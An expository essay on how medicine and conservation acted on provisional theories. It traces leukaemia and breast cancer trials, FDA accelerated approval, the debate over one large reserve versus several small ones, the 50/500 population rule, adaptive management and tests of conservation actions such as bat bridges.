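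In a trial published in 1963, Emil Freireich and colleagues matched patients in pairs after steroids had put them into remission. They gave one patient in each pair mercaptopurine and the other a placebo. Median remission was about 23 weeks on the drug and 8 weeks on the placebo. Because patients relapsed so quickly, 21 pairs were enough to show a clear difference.

In experiments on mice, Howard Skipper, a researcher in Alabama, found that a given dose kills roughly the same fraction of leukaemic cells however many there are, and that one surviving cell can be enough to kill the mouse. Suppose a child has a trillion leukaemic cells and each course of treatment kills 99.9 per cent of them. The first course leaves a billion, the second a million, the third a thousand and the fourth about one. The child may look healthy after the first course, but that is much too early to stop treatment. This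 calculation leaves out regrowth between courses and cells that resist the drug. Resistance was a reason to combine drugs that work in different ways, since a cell that survives one may not survive another.

Freireich and his colleague Emil Frei wanted to give four drugs together, a combination called VAMP. The ASCO Post's *The formative years of medical oncology in the United States* reports that their cooperative group at first vetoed its large-scale use as too risky, and that they got permission to work separately at the National Cancer Institute. Freireich later recalled in MD Anderson's *The man who helped cure childhood leukemia* that critics called him "unethical and inhumane". He put the remission rate at 90 per cent, while The ASCO Post gives 60 per cent. Either rate was encouraging, though patients in remission were not necessarily cured.

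### The Total Therapy studies

Donald Pinkel, the first director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, set out to cure the disease. His "Total Therapy" began with drugs to bring about a remission, then treated the brain and spinal cord, and ended with two to three years of further chemotherapy. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022) reviews the whole series. The early studies were small, and each changed something that had gone wrong in the one before.

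| Study | Children treated | Reached remission | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 15 | 13 | Two stayed in remission for more than six years |
| III | 26 | 24 | Five cured; half relapsed first in the nervous system |
| IV | 50 | 45 | Median marrow remission of 33 months on full doses and 16 on half doses |
| V | 35 | 32 | 18 still in first remission 20 years after treatment ended |
| VI | 110 | 94 | Leukaemia in the nervous system in about 4 per cent with preventive irradiation and 55 per cent without |

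Study III showed that the main obstacle was getting drugs into the brain. Most reached it poorly, so leukaemic cells survived there and the disease returned. In Study IV, Pinkel's team left out preventive irradiation and randomly assigned 42 children to full or half doses of chemotherapy. Full doses kept the marrow clear for twice as long, but all four children who died during continued treatment were receiving full doses.

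Study V, which began in December 1967, combined full drug doses, injections of methotrexate into the spinal fluid, and radiation aimed only at the head, at twice the dose used in Study III. *Lessons from 20 years of curative therapy of childhood acute leukaemia* (Pinkel, 1992) reports that about half the children were cured, compared with a fifth in Study III. Nobody had randomly assigned children between the two studies, so better nursing or infection control could account for part of the difference. Study VI addressed that doubt by randomising which children received irradiation. It also tested the week of intensive chemotherapy early in remission that had been in the programme from the start, and found that it made no difference.

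Many colleagues thought it irresponsible to announce in 1971 that the disease was curable. But the gains soon appeared outside specialist research hospitals. *Childhood cancer survival trends in Queensland 1956-80* reports that five-year survival in the Australian state was 2.2 per cent in the earliest group of patients, 6.6 per cent in the next group, which ended in 1972, and 45 per cent in the group after that.

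Some of the later progress came from using less treatment. In Study VIII, children received one, two, three or four drugs during remission, and those on two did best, although the difference was not statistically significant. Pinkel thought that the extra drugs were less effective and that their side effects forced doctors to reduce the doses of the better ones. Irradiation had stunted children's growth and caused second cancers. In one report, more than half the survivors who had taken doxorubicin had significant heart disease 5 to 15 years later. Researchers could discover such harms only by continuing to follow the children after their treatment had succeeded by the original measure.

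Preventive irradiation had been essential to the first cures, but it also harmed patients. Trials eventually showed that drugs injected into the spinal fluid could replace it. St. Jude's fifteenth study left out irradiation for every patient and reached a five-year survival rate of 94 per cent, according to *Integration of Next-Generation Sequencing to Treat Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia with Targetable Lesions*.

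### Why the protocols added up

A protocol is a written plan that specifies which patients receive which drugs, at what dose and for how long, so that one hospital can repeat what another did. When a new treatment does better than the existing one in a trial, it becomes the standard that the next treatment has to beat, even if researchers don't agree on why it works.

Improving treatment without a settled theory depends on getting answers quickly. Doctors can tell whether a child with leukaemia is in remission after four to six weeks of treatment, and most relapses come within a few years. Cooperative groups also save time by enrolling enough patients for trials that no single hospital could complete. They matter more as treatment improves, because an increase in survival from 90 to 92 per cent is much harder to detect than the effect Farber saw in 16 children.

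A recent trial by the Children's Oncology Group, a large North American network, followed the same pattern. *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (2024) tested a drug that brings the patient's immune cells into contact with leukaemic ones. All the children received the existing chemotherapy, and half also received blinatumomab. MDedge reports that after three years 96.0 per cent of the 718 children given both were alive and free of disease, compared with 87.9 per cent of the 722 given chemotherapy alone. The investigators now regard the combination as the standard treatment for most children with this leukaemia, so future trials will probably have to improve on it.

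The procedure can also run out of things to try. *Integrating Blinatumomab in the Frontline Treatment in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* points out that survival had barely changed for nearly two decades because patients could not tolerate more chemotherapy. Rearranging old drugs had already produced most of the gains it could, and blinatumomab came from research on how immune cells recognise their targets. Better protocols also didn't help children who couldn't get them. In 1992 Pinkel guessed that doctors cured fewer than a tenth of patients in developing countries, and survival there is still much lower than in rich countries.

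### The operation that went too far

Surgeons treating breast cancer had a clearer theory, and it misled them for most of a century. William Halsted, a surgeon in Baltimore, believed that the disease spread outward from the breast, first to the lymph nodes of the armpit and only then to the rest of the body. If so, a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove it before it spread further. His radical mastectomy removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nodes in the armpit. It left many women with a hollow chest, a swollen arm and a stiff shoulder.

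In 1894 Halsted reported that cancer had returned near the site of his operation in only 3 of 50 women, far fewer than other surgeons had reported. This was an achievement, but breast cancer usually kills by reaching organs such as the lungs, liver or brain. Preventing its return in the chest wall would save women's lives only if the cancer had not already spread further, and whether it had was still unsettled. Siddhartha Mukherjee estimates in *The Emperor of All Maladies* (2010) that about half a million women had the operation between 1891 and 1981.

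Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, led NSABP B-04, a trial that began in 1971 and compared radical mastectomy with less extensive surgery. Among 1,079 women whose armpit nodes seemed normal on examination, some had a radical mastectomy and others had only the breast removed, with or without radiotherapy. Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed to contain cancer, had either a radical mastectomy or removal of the breast with radiotherapy. *Twenty-Five-Year Follow-up of a Randomized Trial Comparing Radical Mastectomy, Total Mastectomy, and Total Mastectomy Followed by Irradiation* (Fisher et al., 2002) reported no significant difference in survival between treatments in either group.

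Leaving cancerous lymph nodes in place did not appear to shorten women's lives, which was especially damaging to Halsted's theory. About 40 per cent of the women with apparently normal nodes who had the radical operation were found to have cancer in them. Because treatment was assigned at random, roughly the same proportion of those who had only the breast removed must have had cancerous nodes too, which the surgeons had left in place. Fewer than one in five of the women who had only the breast removed later developed confirmed cancer in the armpit, and as a group they lived about as long as the others. If cancer spread through the nodes to the rest of the body, as Halsted thought, they should have done worse.

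Fisher concluded that breast cancer is often a disease of the whole body by the time a doctor finds it. That was also too simple, because local treatment does affect survival to some extent. In 2005, the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group pooled the results of trials and found that preventing four local recurrences avoids about one death over the next 15 years. But B-04 compared operations, so women could benefit from its result whether or not Fisher was right about how cancer spreads.

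The correction took more than seventy years partly because surgeons judged Halsted's operation by local recurrence instead of survival. The operation did reduce local recurrence, and surgeons could see this in their own patients. Survival took years to observe, and it improved anyway as women came to hospital with smaller tumours. Between the wars, the London surgeon Geoffrey Keynes reported good results with radium and much smaller operations, but his patients were not part of a randomised trial, so surgeons who disliked his conclusion could dismiss his results. To run such a trial, surgeons would have had to tell patients that they did not know whether the standard operation was necessary.

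### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

By the 1980s oncologists knew how to run randomised trials, but tens of thousands of women received a harsh treatment before trials of it were finished. Chemotherapy kills dividing cells, including those in the bone marrow, which limits the dose. Doctors began to remove some of a patient's marrow, or blood cells with the same function, give drug doses that would otherwise have been lethal, and then return the cells. They reasoned, much as Skipper had, that if a dose kills a fixed fraction of the cancer, a larger dose should kill a larger fraction and might kill all of it.

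The early studies that seemed to support high-dose chemotherapy had no control groups, and doctors had chosen women who were relatively young and fit and whose tumours had often already responded to drugs. Rahman and colleagues (1997) looked back at 1,581 women with advanced breast cancer who had received ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for high doses survived for a median of 30 months, compared with 17 months for the rest. Selecting such patients could therefore, by itself, make a new treatment look better than ordinary chemotherapy.

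In *False Hope* (2007), a history of the episode, Richard Rettig and colleagues estimate that more than 30,000 women had the procedure. Many insurers at first refused to pay for it because they considered it experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded 89 million dollars to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died after her insurer refused to cover it, and several states later required coverage. Hospitals earned money from transplants, and patients with little time left wanted what sounded like the stronger treatment. Because they could get it outside a trial, few agreed to join one and take a 50 per cent chance of not getting it.

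The main American trial in advanced disease therefore took most of the 1990s. Stadtmauer and colleagues (2000) enrolled 553 women and randomised the 199 who had responded to initial treatment and were willing and able to continue. After three years, 32 per cent of those given a transplant were alive, compared with 38 per cent on conventional chemotherapy, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a trial for women whose cancer had reached at least ten lymph nodes, Peters and colleagues (2005) found that five-year survival was 71 per cent with either high-dose or lower-dose treatment, although the high-dose treatment killed 33 women and the lower dose killed none.

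Fraud by Werner Bezwoda, an oncologist in Johannesburg, added to the delay. He had reported randomised trials in which transplants showed large benefits. When researchers presented five trials at a major conference in 1999, his was the only one that clearly favoured transplants. American investigators visited his hospital early the next year and could not verify his results, and he admitted to misrepresenting them.

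Later, Berry and colleagues (2011) pooled 15 trials with 6,210 high-risk patients and found that high doses delayed relapse somewhat but did not significantly lengthen life. The theory was partly right, since more drug did hold back more cancer. Pinkel had already warned in a 1992 review that in leukaemia, beyond a certain dose, extra toxicity cancels the extra benefit, and that marrow transplants in first remission did no better than chemotherapy alone. Breast cancer is a different disease, so his review didn't settle the question, but it was a good reason to insist on finishing the trials first.

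### What mechanism added

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the best example of a treatment that researchers derived from the cause of a cancer. In 1960, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' leukaemic cells. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that it formed when two chromosomes exchanged pieces. Others then found that the exchange joins two genes into one, which produces an enzyme that constantly signals the cell to multiply. Imatinib blocks that enzyme.

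O'Brien and colleagues (2003) compared imatinib with the existing drug treatment in 1,106 patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. After 18 months, doctors could no longer find the abnormal chromosome in the marrow of about 76 per cent of those on imatinib, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Ten years after the trial began, 83 per cent of the imatinib group were alive. Earlier treatments had done little to change the course of the disease for most patients. According to the Duke Cancer Institute, imatinib, approved in 2001, made the disease easy to treat with a pill.

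That approval came four decades after the discovery of the chromosome. By then, some of the children in Pinkel's fifth study had been well for more than thirty years. St. Jude's later protocols also include imatinib for children whose lymphoblastic leukaemia carries the same chromosome.

Most cancers do not depend so heavily on one abnormality. Le Tourneau and colleagues (2015) randomised 195 patients with various advanced cancers to receive either a drug that matched a molecular abnormality in their tumour or their doctor's choice of treatment. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 2.3 months with matched drugs and 2.0 months without. The trial used the matched drugs only outside their approved purposes, so it isn't evidence against targeted drugs in general, but it shows that a plausible match between drug and mutation still needs testing.

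### What kind of disease is cancer?

According to the somatic mutation theory, which most cancer biologists accept in some form, cancer begins when a cell acquires changes in its DNA that let it multiply and survive when it shouldn't. Its descendants acquire further changes, and the most successful lineages take over. The theory explains why people who inherit certain damaged genes are prone to cancer, and why drugs like imatinib work.

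Since the 1990s, Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, biologists at Tufts University, have defended a rival theory called the tissue organisation field theory. They argue that cancer arises when interactions between the cells of a tissue break down, and that mutations are mostly a consequence. They also think cells multiply by default, so researchers should ask what normally restrains them. In one experiment, they and their colleagues separated the lining cells of rats' mammary glands from the surrounding tissue. Tumours developed when they exposed the surrounding tissue to a carcinogen, whether or not they had exposed the lining cells (Maffini and colleagues, 2004, *The stroma as a crucial target in rat mammary gland carcinogenesis*).

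More recent evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the mutation theory. Martincorena and colleagues (2018) found that by middle age, cells with mutations in cancer-linked genes cover much of the lining of a healthy oesophagus, yet most people never develop cancer there. Those mutations are evidently not enough to cause cancer by themselves. But a tissue theory does not easily explain why blocking the product of a single joined gene can control a leukaemia for decades.

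The philosopher Anya Plutynski, in *Explaining Cancer* (2018), doubts that biologists have to choose one theory of cancer. She treats cancer as a varied group of diseases with causes at several scales, from genes to tissues to a person's surroundings. Researchers focus on different causes because they want to explain, predict or prevent different things. This seems right about most of the work, but not about everything Soto and Sonnenschein claim, because mutations can't be both a main cause of a particular tumour and just a by-product of it.

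The dispute has little effect on whether a doctor should prescribe a drug that has done well in a good trial, but it has more effect on which drugs researchers think of testing. Vemurafenib blocks the protein made by a mutated gene called BRAF. It shrinks about half of melanomas with the mutation, but in a study of 21 patients with bowel cancer and the same mutation, it produced a clear response in only one. Researchers who had expected the mutation to determine the treatment looked for an explanation, and found that bowel cancer cells respond to the drug by switching on another growth signal. This suggested blocking both the BRAF protein and the other signal, which doctors now do.

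### Approving first and confirming later

Patients with a fatal disease may not live to see a trial finished. In 1992, partly under pressure from AIDS activists, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created "accelerated approval" for drugs that treat serious conditions and seem to offer something existing treatments don't. The company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure that must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. In cancer, the surrogate is often the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail or the company does not pursue them diligently.

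Blinatumomab went through this process successfully. According to *Moving the Needle in KMT2A Rearranged Pediatric B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, the FDA approved it in 2014 for adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, based on a study without a control group in which 43 per cent of patients had remissions. A randomised trial then found that median survival was 7.7 months with blinatumomab and 4.0 months with chemotherapy.

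The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 after a trial in which the drug roughly doubled the median time before the disease got worse, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Later trials found a much smaller delay and no improvement in survival, while some patients suffered bleeding or dangerously high blood pressure. The FDA withdrew the approval in November 2011, over the objections of the manufacturer and of patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive.

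Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had received regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still pending. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown within five years to lengthen life or improve its quality. The FDA had therefore converted some to regular approval based on another surrogate, often delayed tumour growth. Such a delay may be worth having if it spares patients symptoms, but Halsted's results showed that controlling a tumour for longer does not always lengthen life.

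The policy can be justified even if the rate of confirmation is low. When a disease is fatal and nothing else works, it can make sense to offer a drug that will probably fail, by the same threshold reasoning that applied to endangered species. The case for offering the drug is much weaker if it is toxic, another treatment exists, or nobody ever finds out whether the drug worked.

Congress tried to deal with the last problem in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also makes companies report on their progress every six months and makes approval easier to withdraw. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way only if it had a realistic completion date and had begun enrolling patients. Starting early matters because a trial is harder to finish once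 the drug is on sale. Patients who can get the drug by prescription have little reason to accept random assignment, as the researchers studying marrow transplants had discovered.

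## What happened when conservation acted on provisional theories?

Conservation biologists also applied ideas before anyone had confirmed them, but no regulator required them to finish the tests. A rule for laying out nature reserves entered international guidance within five years of its publication. Governments now report on biodiversity using a measure based on a rule about how many animals a population needs. Testing either rule is slow because a species can persist in a reserve for decades before it disappears.

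### One large reserve or several small ones?

The rule for reserves came from Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson's 1967 theory that the number of species on an island settles at the level where new arrivals balance extinctions. Large islands support bigger populations, so fewer species die out there, and islands near the mainland receive more arrivals. Wilson and his student Daniel Simberloff tested the idea by fumigating tiny mangrove islands off Florida to kill the insects and spiders. Within about a year, most of the islands had roughly as many species as before.

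In 1975 Jared Diamond treated nature reserves as islands surrounded by farmland. He concluded that reserves should be large, compact and close together, and that one large reserve should hold more species than several small ones with the same total area. Other ecologists published similar advice at about the same time, and Simberloff (1994) notes in *Conservation Biology and Fragility of Island Ecosystems* that people dispute where it originated. The preference for a single large reserve became standard worldwide after the International Union for Conservation of Nature repeated it in 1980, according to *Resolving the SLOSS dilemma for biodiversity conservation* (Fahrig, Watling and colleagues, 2022).

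By then Simberloff and Lawrence Abele had already objected, in 1976, that the island theory does not favour either layout. The reason lies in the species-area relation, an equation that ecologists fit to counts from places of different sizes:

*S* = *cA*ᶻ

Here *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, and *c* is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism. The exponent *z* describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. Per Square Mile's *Nature’s burning library* (2012) gives the rule of thumb that an island a tenth of the size has half as many species, which corresponds to a *z* of about 0.3.

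Suppose a reserve of 1,000 square kilometres holds 100 species. With a *z* of 0.3, a reserve of 500 square kilometres should hold 100 × 0.5^0.3, or about 81. Two such reserves cover the same total area as the large one, and together they could hold anywhere from 81 species, if both contain the same ones, to 162, if they have none in common. They hold more species than the large reserve if they share fewer than 62, and fewer if they share more than 62. For example, they hold 81 + 81 − 50 = 112 species if they share 50, but only 92 if they share 70.

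The equation gives the number of species in each reserve but not how many species the reserves share, which depends on how similar their habitats are. Two halves of one wood will share most of their species, while a marsh and a dry hillside will share few.

Diamond replied in 1976 that counting species treats them all as equal, when reserves should serve those that cannot survive without them. A small wood may be full of birds that also do well in gardens, and no number of small woods will support a tiger. This is a good argument for large reserves, but it differs from his original one and depends on which species a planner wants to keep.

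### What the counts found

Ecologists began to compare sets of sites with the same total area. In *Refuge Design and Island Biogeographic Theory*, Simberloff and Abele (1982) used published data to reject another ecologist's theoretical conclusion that one large site generally holds more species. They found no clear case where it did, and many where several small sites held more. More recently, Riva and Fahrig analysed 76 data sets covering 4,401 species. Species accumulated faster across many small patches in 45.2 per cent of cases and across a few large ones in 19.9 per cent. Reptiles and amphibians showed the reverse pattern.

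Fahrig and colleagues suggest several reasons why many small patches may do better than a few large ones. Small patches scattered across a region include more kinds of habitat, and a fire or disease that strikes one patch may not reach the others. They predict that a few large patches will do better only where animals seldom move between patches, the habitats are similar, and spreading the risk brings little benefit.

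A count of species on one day cannot show how long they will stay. Soulé conceded in 1985 that several small sites can contain as many species as one large site, but added that species generally die out faster in small ones. Margules and colleagues (1994) compared 1974 and 1985 surveys of plants on limestone pavements in Yorkshire. The best set of 14 sites that planners could have chosen in 1974 would have lost 18 of its 50 target species by 1985, although it would still have done better than the 14 largest sites. Near Manaus, in Brazil, the biologist Thomas Lovejoy persuaded ranchers to leave blocks of rainforest standing when they cleared the land around them. Ferraz and colleagues (2003) estimated that blocks of 100 hectares lose half their forest-floor and understorey bird species in less than 15 years.

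If different patches lose different species, even rapid losses do not show whether one large patch or several small ones would hold more species. *Landscape-scale habitat fragmentation is positively related to biodiversity, despite patch-scale ecosystem decay* (2022) reports that several small patches can together hold more species than one large patch, even when each has fewer. To settle this, ecologists would need to follow sets of patches of equal total area for decades, and few studies have done so.

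The most prominent recent study, *Species turnover does not rescue biodiversity in fragmented landscapes* (Gonçalves-Souza, Chase and colleagues, 2025), made a slightly different comparison, between samples from continuous forest and samples from nearby fragments. It used records of 4,006 species from 37 places on six continents. A typical pair of fragments held 12.1 per cent fewer species than a pair of sites in continuous forest. The fragments differed more from one another in their species, but only because they were further apart, and the extra difference disappeared when the researchers compared neighbouring sites.

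The fragmented places usually also had less forest. Fahrig and other ecologists reanalysed the same data in 2026, treating the percentage of forest nearby and the number of patches as separate variables, and concluded that the number of patches had no effect of its own. Martínez-Lanfranco, in *Habitat amount control is necessary but not sufficient*, doubts that the data can support this conclusion either. The fragmented landscape had both less forest and more patches in 31 of the 37 pairs, and the amounts of forest differed by five percentage points or less in only three. With so few pairs that had similar amounts of forest, statistical adjustment can do little to separate the two effects.

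The answer probably also varies by region. In Brazil's Atlantic Forest, *Effects of Deforestation and Fragmentation on Tree Beta Diversity and Endemism* found that sites differed less in their tree species where there were more fragments, perhaps because the same hardy, widespread trees took over. That would remove the main advantage of having several sites.

Planners can still conclude that losing forest harms species, which both sides accept, and that a large reserve is usually better than a single smaller one. A large reserve may be essential for big animals or for natural fires and floods. But ecologists have not shown that one large reserve is generally better than several small ones of equal total area, and surveyed groups of small reserves tend to have more species.

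The rule favouring large patches has nevertheless affected policy. Fahrig and colleagues report that Mexico's programme to pay landowners for preserving forest raised its minimum patch size from 25 to 100 hectares, which excluded most of the remaining patches. In Ontario, forestry policy recommended cutting down the small pieces of remaining forest to make it less fragmented. Diamond had advised planners on how to arrange a given amount of protected land. He had not said that small patches were worthless, but a preference for large ones is easy to turn into a minimum size.

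### The 50/500 rule

In 1986 Soulé and Simberloff proposed that planners stop arguing about the number of reserves and instead choose the species that matter most, work out how many individuals each needs, and then find enough land. This approach relied on another provisional rule, for how many individuals a species needs.

The 50/500 rule appeared in 1980, in a book that Soulé edited with Bruce Wilcox. In separate chapters, Soulé and the Australian geneticist Ian Franklin argued that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious harm from inbreeding in the short term. Franklin added that it needs about 500 to keep its ability to evolve.

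Effective population size, or *N*ₑ, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. In the idealised population, numbers stay constant and every adult has the same chance of becoming a parent. Real populations usually fall well short of these conditions. If 10 males and 90 females breed, for example, half of the next generation's genes come from only 10 animals. The standard formula is four times the number of breeding males times the number of breeding females, divided by their total. Here it gives (4 × 10 × 90)/100, or 36, so a herd of 100 breeding animals can lose variation as fast as an idealised population of 36.

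In an idealised population of effective size *N*ₑ, inbreeding increases by 1/(2*N*ₑ) per generation. At an effective size of 50, the increase is 1 per cent, a rate that animal breeders had found livestock could generally tolerate. But while such a population keeps about 90 per cent of its original genetic variation after 10 generations, it keeps only about 37 per cent after 100, so 50 was never meant as a safe size for the long term.

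The figure of 500 comes from balancing the heritable variation that chance removes against the variation that mutation adds. In a population of effective size *N*ₑ, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of a trait's heritable variation each generation, so gains and losses balance when that variation is 2*N*ₑ times the amount mutation adds. Geneticists had estimated from experiments on fruit fly bristle numbers that mutation adds about a thousandth as much variation per generation as the environment causes. At an effective size of 500, heritable variation would therefore equal the variation caused by the environment (2 × 500 × 0.001 = 1). Half the variation between individuals would then be heritable, which is typical for bristles.

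Fruit-fly bristles are thin evidence for a minimum effective population size of 500. Russell Lande argued in 1995 that about nine in ten mutations affecting the bristles are harmful and contribute nothing to future adaptation. If only a tenth of the new variation is useful, the effective size has to be ten times as large, or 5,000.

Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) proposed a smaller change, to 100 and 1,000. They pointed out that inbreeding does more damage in the wild than in captivity, where keepers provide food and protection, and that 500 is too few to maintain the variation that affects survival and reproduction. Their lower figure was close to the one Soulé gave in 1985, when he put the threshold for inbreeding at an effective size of "less than 50 to 100".

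Franklin himself rejected the doubling in a 2014 reply with Fred Allendorf and Ian Jamieson, which argued that the new evidence did not justify it. Allendorf and Jamieson had also warned in 2012 that people were misusing the rule to judge whether a species could survive. The disagreement is partly about how much precision to expect. The inputs are so uncertain that it is hard to make a case for or against doubling the number, but if a government uses it to decide which species to give up on, doubling it puts more species below the cutoff.

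The histories of two very small populations support the theory's reasoning more strongly than its exact figures. By the early 1990s only 20 to 30 adult Florida panthers remained, and many had kinked tails, heart defects or undescended testicles. In 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas. Johnson and colleagues (2010) found that the population tripled, the defects became rarer, and kittens with Texan ancestry survived better. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, was down to 51 birds in 1995. It suffers from infertile eggs, as one would expect from the theory, but intensive care has since brought it above 200. Its effective size was far below 50, so that figure was not a point of no return.

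### The 500 threshold in international policy

In December 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of goals and targets for protecting nature. Countries are supposed to report its headline indicators, one of which is the proportion of populations within each species that have an effective size above 500. Governments kept this original figure rather than the doubled figure of 1,000. The first reports were due in February 2026.

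Few countries have DNA samples from many wild populations. Without them, assessors can count the adults and assume that the effective size is a tenth of the count, so the threshold effective size of 500 becomes about 5,000 adults. The true ratio varies widely between species, but the shortcut lets countries use records they already have. Mastretta-Yanes and colleagues (2024) tried the indicators on 919 species and other groups in nine countries, and found that 58 per cent of the species had populations too small to maintain their genetic diversity.

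The proportion of populations above the threshold can be misleading on its own, because it can rise when populations die out. If one of a species' ten populations is above the threshold, the score is 10 per cent. If the other nine die out, it becomes 100 per cent. The framework therefore includes a second indicator, the proportion of populations that still survive.

A measure of genetic diversity across a whole species can mislead too. *Large future genetic diversity losses are predicted from conservation indicators* describes simulations in which this diversity hardly changed at first when habitat was lost. In one set, removing about 90 per cent of the habitat in scattered pieces eventually more than doubled the species' overall diversity, because isolated populations became different from one another. *Higher Genetic Diversity Across Several Small Patches* found a similar pattern in a real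 species. Differences between populations are valuable, but they do not help an inbred animal in one of them, which is a reason to check the size of each population separately.

### Learning while managing

Another response to provisional theory is adaptive management, in which managers expect the theory to be wrong and design their work to reveal mistakes. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out this approach in a 1978 book, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed its mathematics in the 1980s.

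Managers first agree on a goal and a list of possible actions. They then work with scientists to write down two or more explanations of how the system works, each of which predicts a different result. They choose an action, measure what happens and give more weight to whichever explanation predicted it better. They use the new weights to make the next decision, then repeat the process.

Suppose a ground-nesting bird is declining and managers think that foxes and poor habitat are equally likely causes. They trap foxes for a year. The managers expect an 80 per cent chance that bird numbers will rise if foxes are the cause, and a 30 per cent chance if habitat is. The numbers rise, so the probability that foxes are the cause goes from 50 per cent to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73 per cent. That is a reason to keep trapping, but a good summer could have produced the same rise.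 The managers would learn faster if they trapped foxes at some sites and left others alone, an approach Walters called active adaptive management.

Fisheries scientists acted on provisional theories on Australia's north-west shelf in the 1980s. After years of trawling, valuable fish had declined and less valuable ones had increased. The cause could have been competition between species, or damage to the sponges and other seabed life that the valuable fish used for shelter. Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues arranged for some areas to be closed to trawlers and another to stay open. The valuable fish increased in the closed areas and continued to decline in the open one, which supported the habitat explanation. Managers then restricted trawling and allowed fishing with traps, which do less damage to the seabed.

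Such cases are rare. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in the literature on biodiversity and ecosystems, but only 61 claimed to be carrying it out. Those 61 described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Some agencies may well practise adaptive management without publishing, so the true number is probably higher, but managers elsewhere can't use results those agencies don't share.

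Walters, who had more reason than most to want these experiments to succeed, reviewed the failures in 2007. He found that agencies rarely paid for enough monitoring, decision-makers did not like to admit uncertainty, and often nobody had both the authority and the patience to see an experiment through. An active experiment also requires an official to manage some places in a way that may prove worse, and to defend this to the people who live or fish there. Doctors running a cancer trial face the same difficulty, but they have ethics committees, consent forms and a public familiar with clinical trials.

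Biology also limits adaptive management, which works best on systems with many similar sites and quick results. The rarest species meet neither condition. With 20 bats left on Christmas Island, for example, managers could not have divided them into a treated group and a control group.

### Common sense and bat bridges

By the early 2000s, some conservationists were asking what managers who were not running experiments relied on. Sutherland, Pullin and colleagues (2004) asked managers in the Broads, a wetland in eastern England, where they had got the information behind their actions. The managers cited common sense in 32 per cent of their 170 answers, personal experience in 22 per cent, and conversations with other managers in the region in 20 per cent. They cited original scientific papers in only four answers, about 2 per cent.

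The survey by Sutherland and his colleagues was small and covered only one wetland. Experience also has value, since someone who has cut reeds for thirty years may know things that no journal has published. But personal experience seldom includes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, a limitation that Halsted's admirers overlooked. Sutherland and his colleagues also found that managers rarely recorded their results in a form that others could use, so managers elsewhere could repeat the same mistake.

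Sutherland's group at Cambridge built the Conservation Evidence database in response. Its staff search journals for tests of actions such as putting up nest boxes or fencing out predators, and summarise each test in plain language, including those that found no benefit. Expert panels then rate how effective each action seems to be. In Walsh, Dicks and Sutherland (2015), 92 conservation managers read summaries of the evidence on 28 ways to protect birds from predators. On average, they changed their minds about nearly half of these methods. The researchers recorded the managers' stated intentions, which are easier to change than their actions.

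Bat bridges are an example of a common-sense idea that needed testing. Many bats follow hedges and lines of trees when they fly out to feed, and new roads cut these routes. Engineers in Britain therefore strung wires or mesh between tall posts on either side of the road, hoping bats would follow these instead and cross safely above the traffic.

Berthinussen and Altringham (2012) watched bats at three of these bridges in northern England. Very few bats used them, even one that had stood for nine years. Most crossed the road along their old route, often low enough for a vehicle to hit them. Where an underpass lay on the exact line of an old route, 96 per cent of bats flew through it. Two other underpasses, which were not on old routes, worked poorly.

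Bats do follow lines in the landscape, but they kept to the lines they already knew. Planners could have learned this by watching the first bat bridge for a summer. Instead, road builders kept putting up more. Several were built on a new road around Norwich after the study had appeared, at a cost of about a million pounds. A bridge satisfies a planning condition once it is built, whether or not bats use it.

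### Does conservation work overall?

In *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (*Science*, 2024), Langhammer, Bull and colleagues made the broadest attempt to answer this question. They looked for studies that measured some part of biodiversity over time, both with and without a conservation action. Of more than 1,400 relevant papers, 186 reported enough data to calculate the rate of change in both cases. Many covered several species or measurements, which gave 665 comparisons, or "trials".

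| Result compared with no action | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity improved, and did better than without action | 45.4% |
| Biodiversity declined, but more slowly than without action | 20.6% |
| Biodiversity improved, but less than without action | 11.6% |
| Biodiversity declined, and did worse than without action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation did better than inaction in two-thirds of trials. But even actions with no effect would have done better about half the time by luck, because each trial counted as positive or negative however small the difference. However, Langhammer and colleagues relied mainly on the average size of the effects, which was clearly positive overall.

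Removing or controlling invasive species and some troublesome native ones had the largest average effect. Reducing habitat loss and managing land sustainably also worked well. Protected areas had a smaller but clear benefit, while the results for limiting hunting and fishing were inconclusive, with only seven trials. But in India, workers who pulled up an invasive alga helped it spread to new places, and in the United States, herbicide meant for alien plants also harmed native wildflowers.

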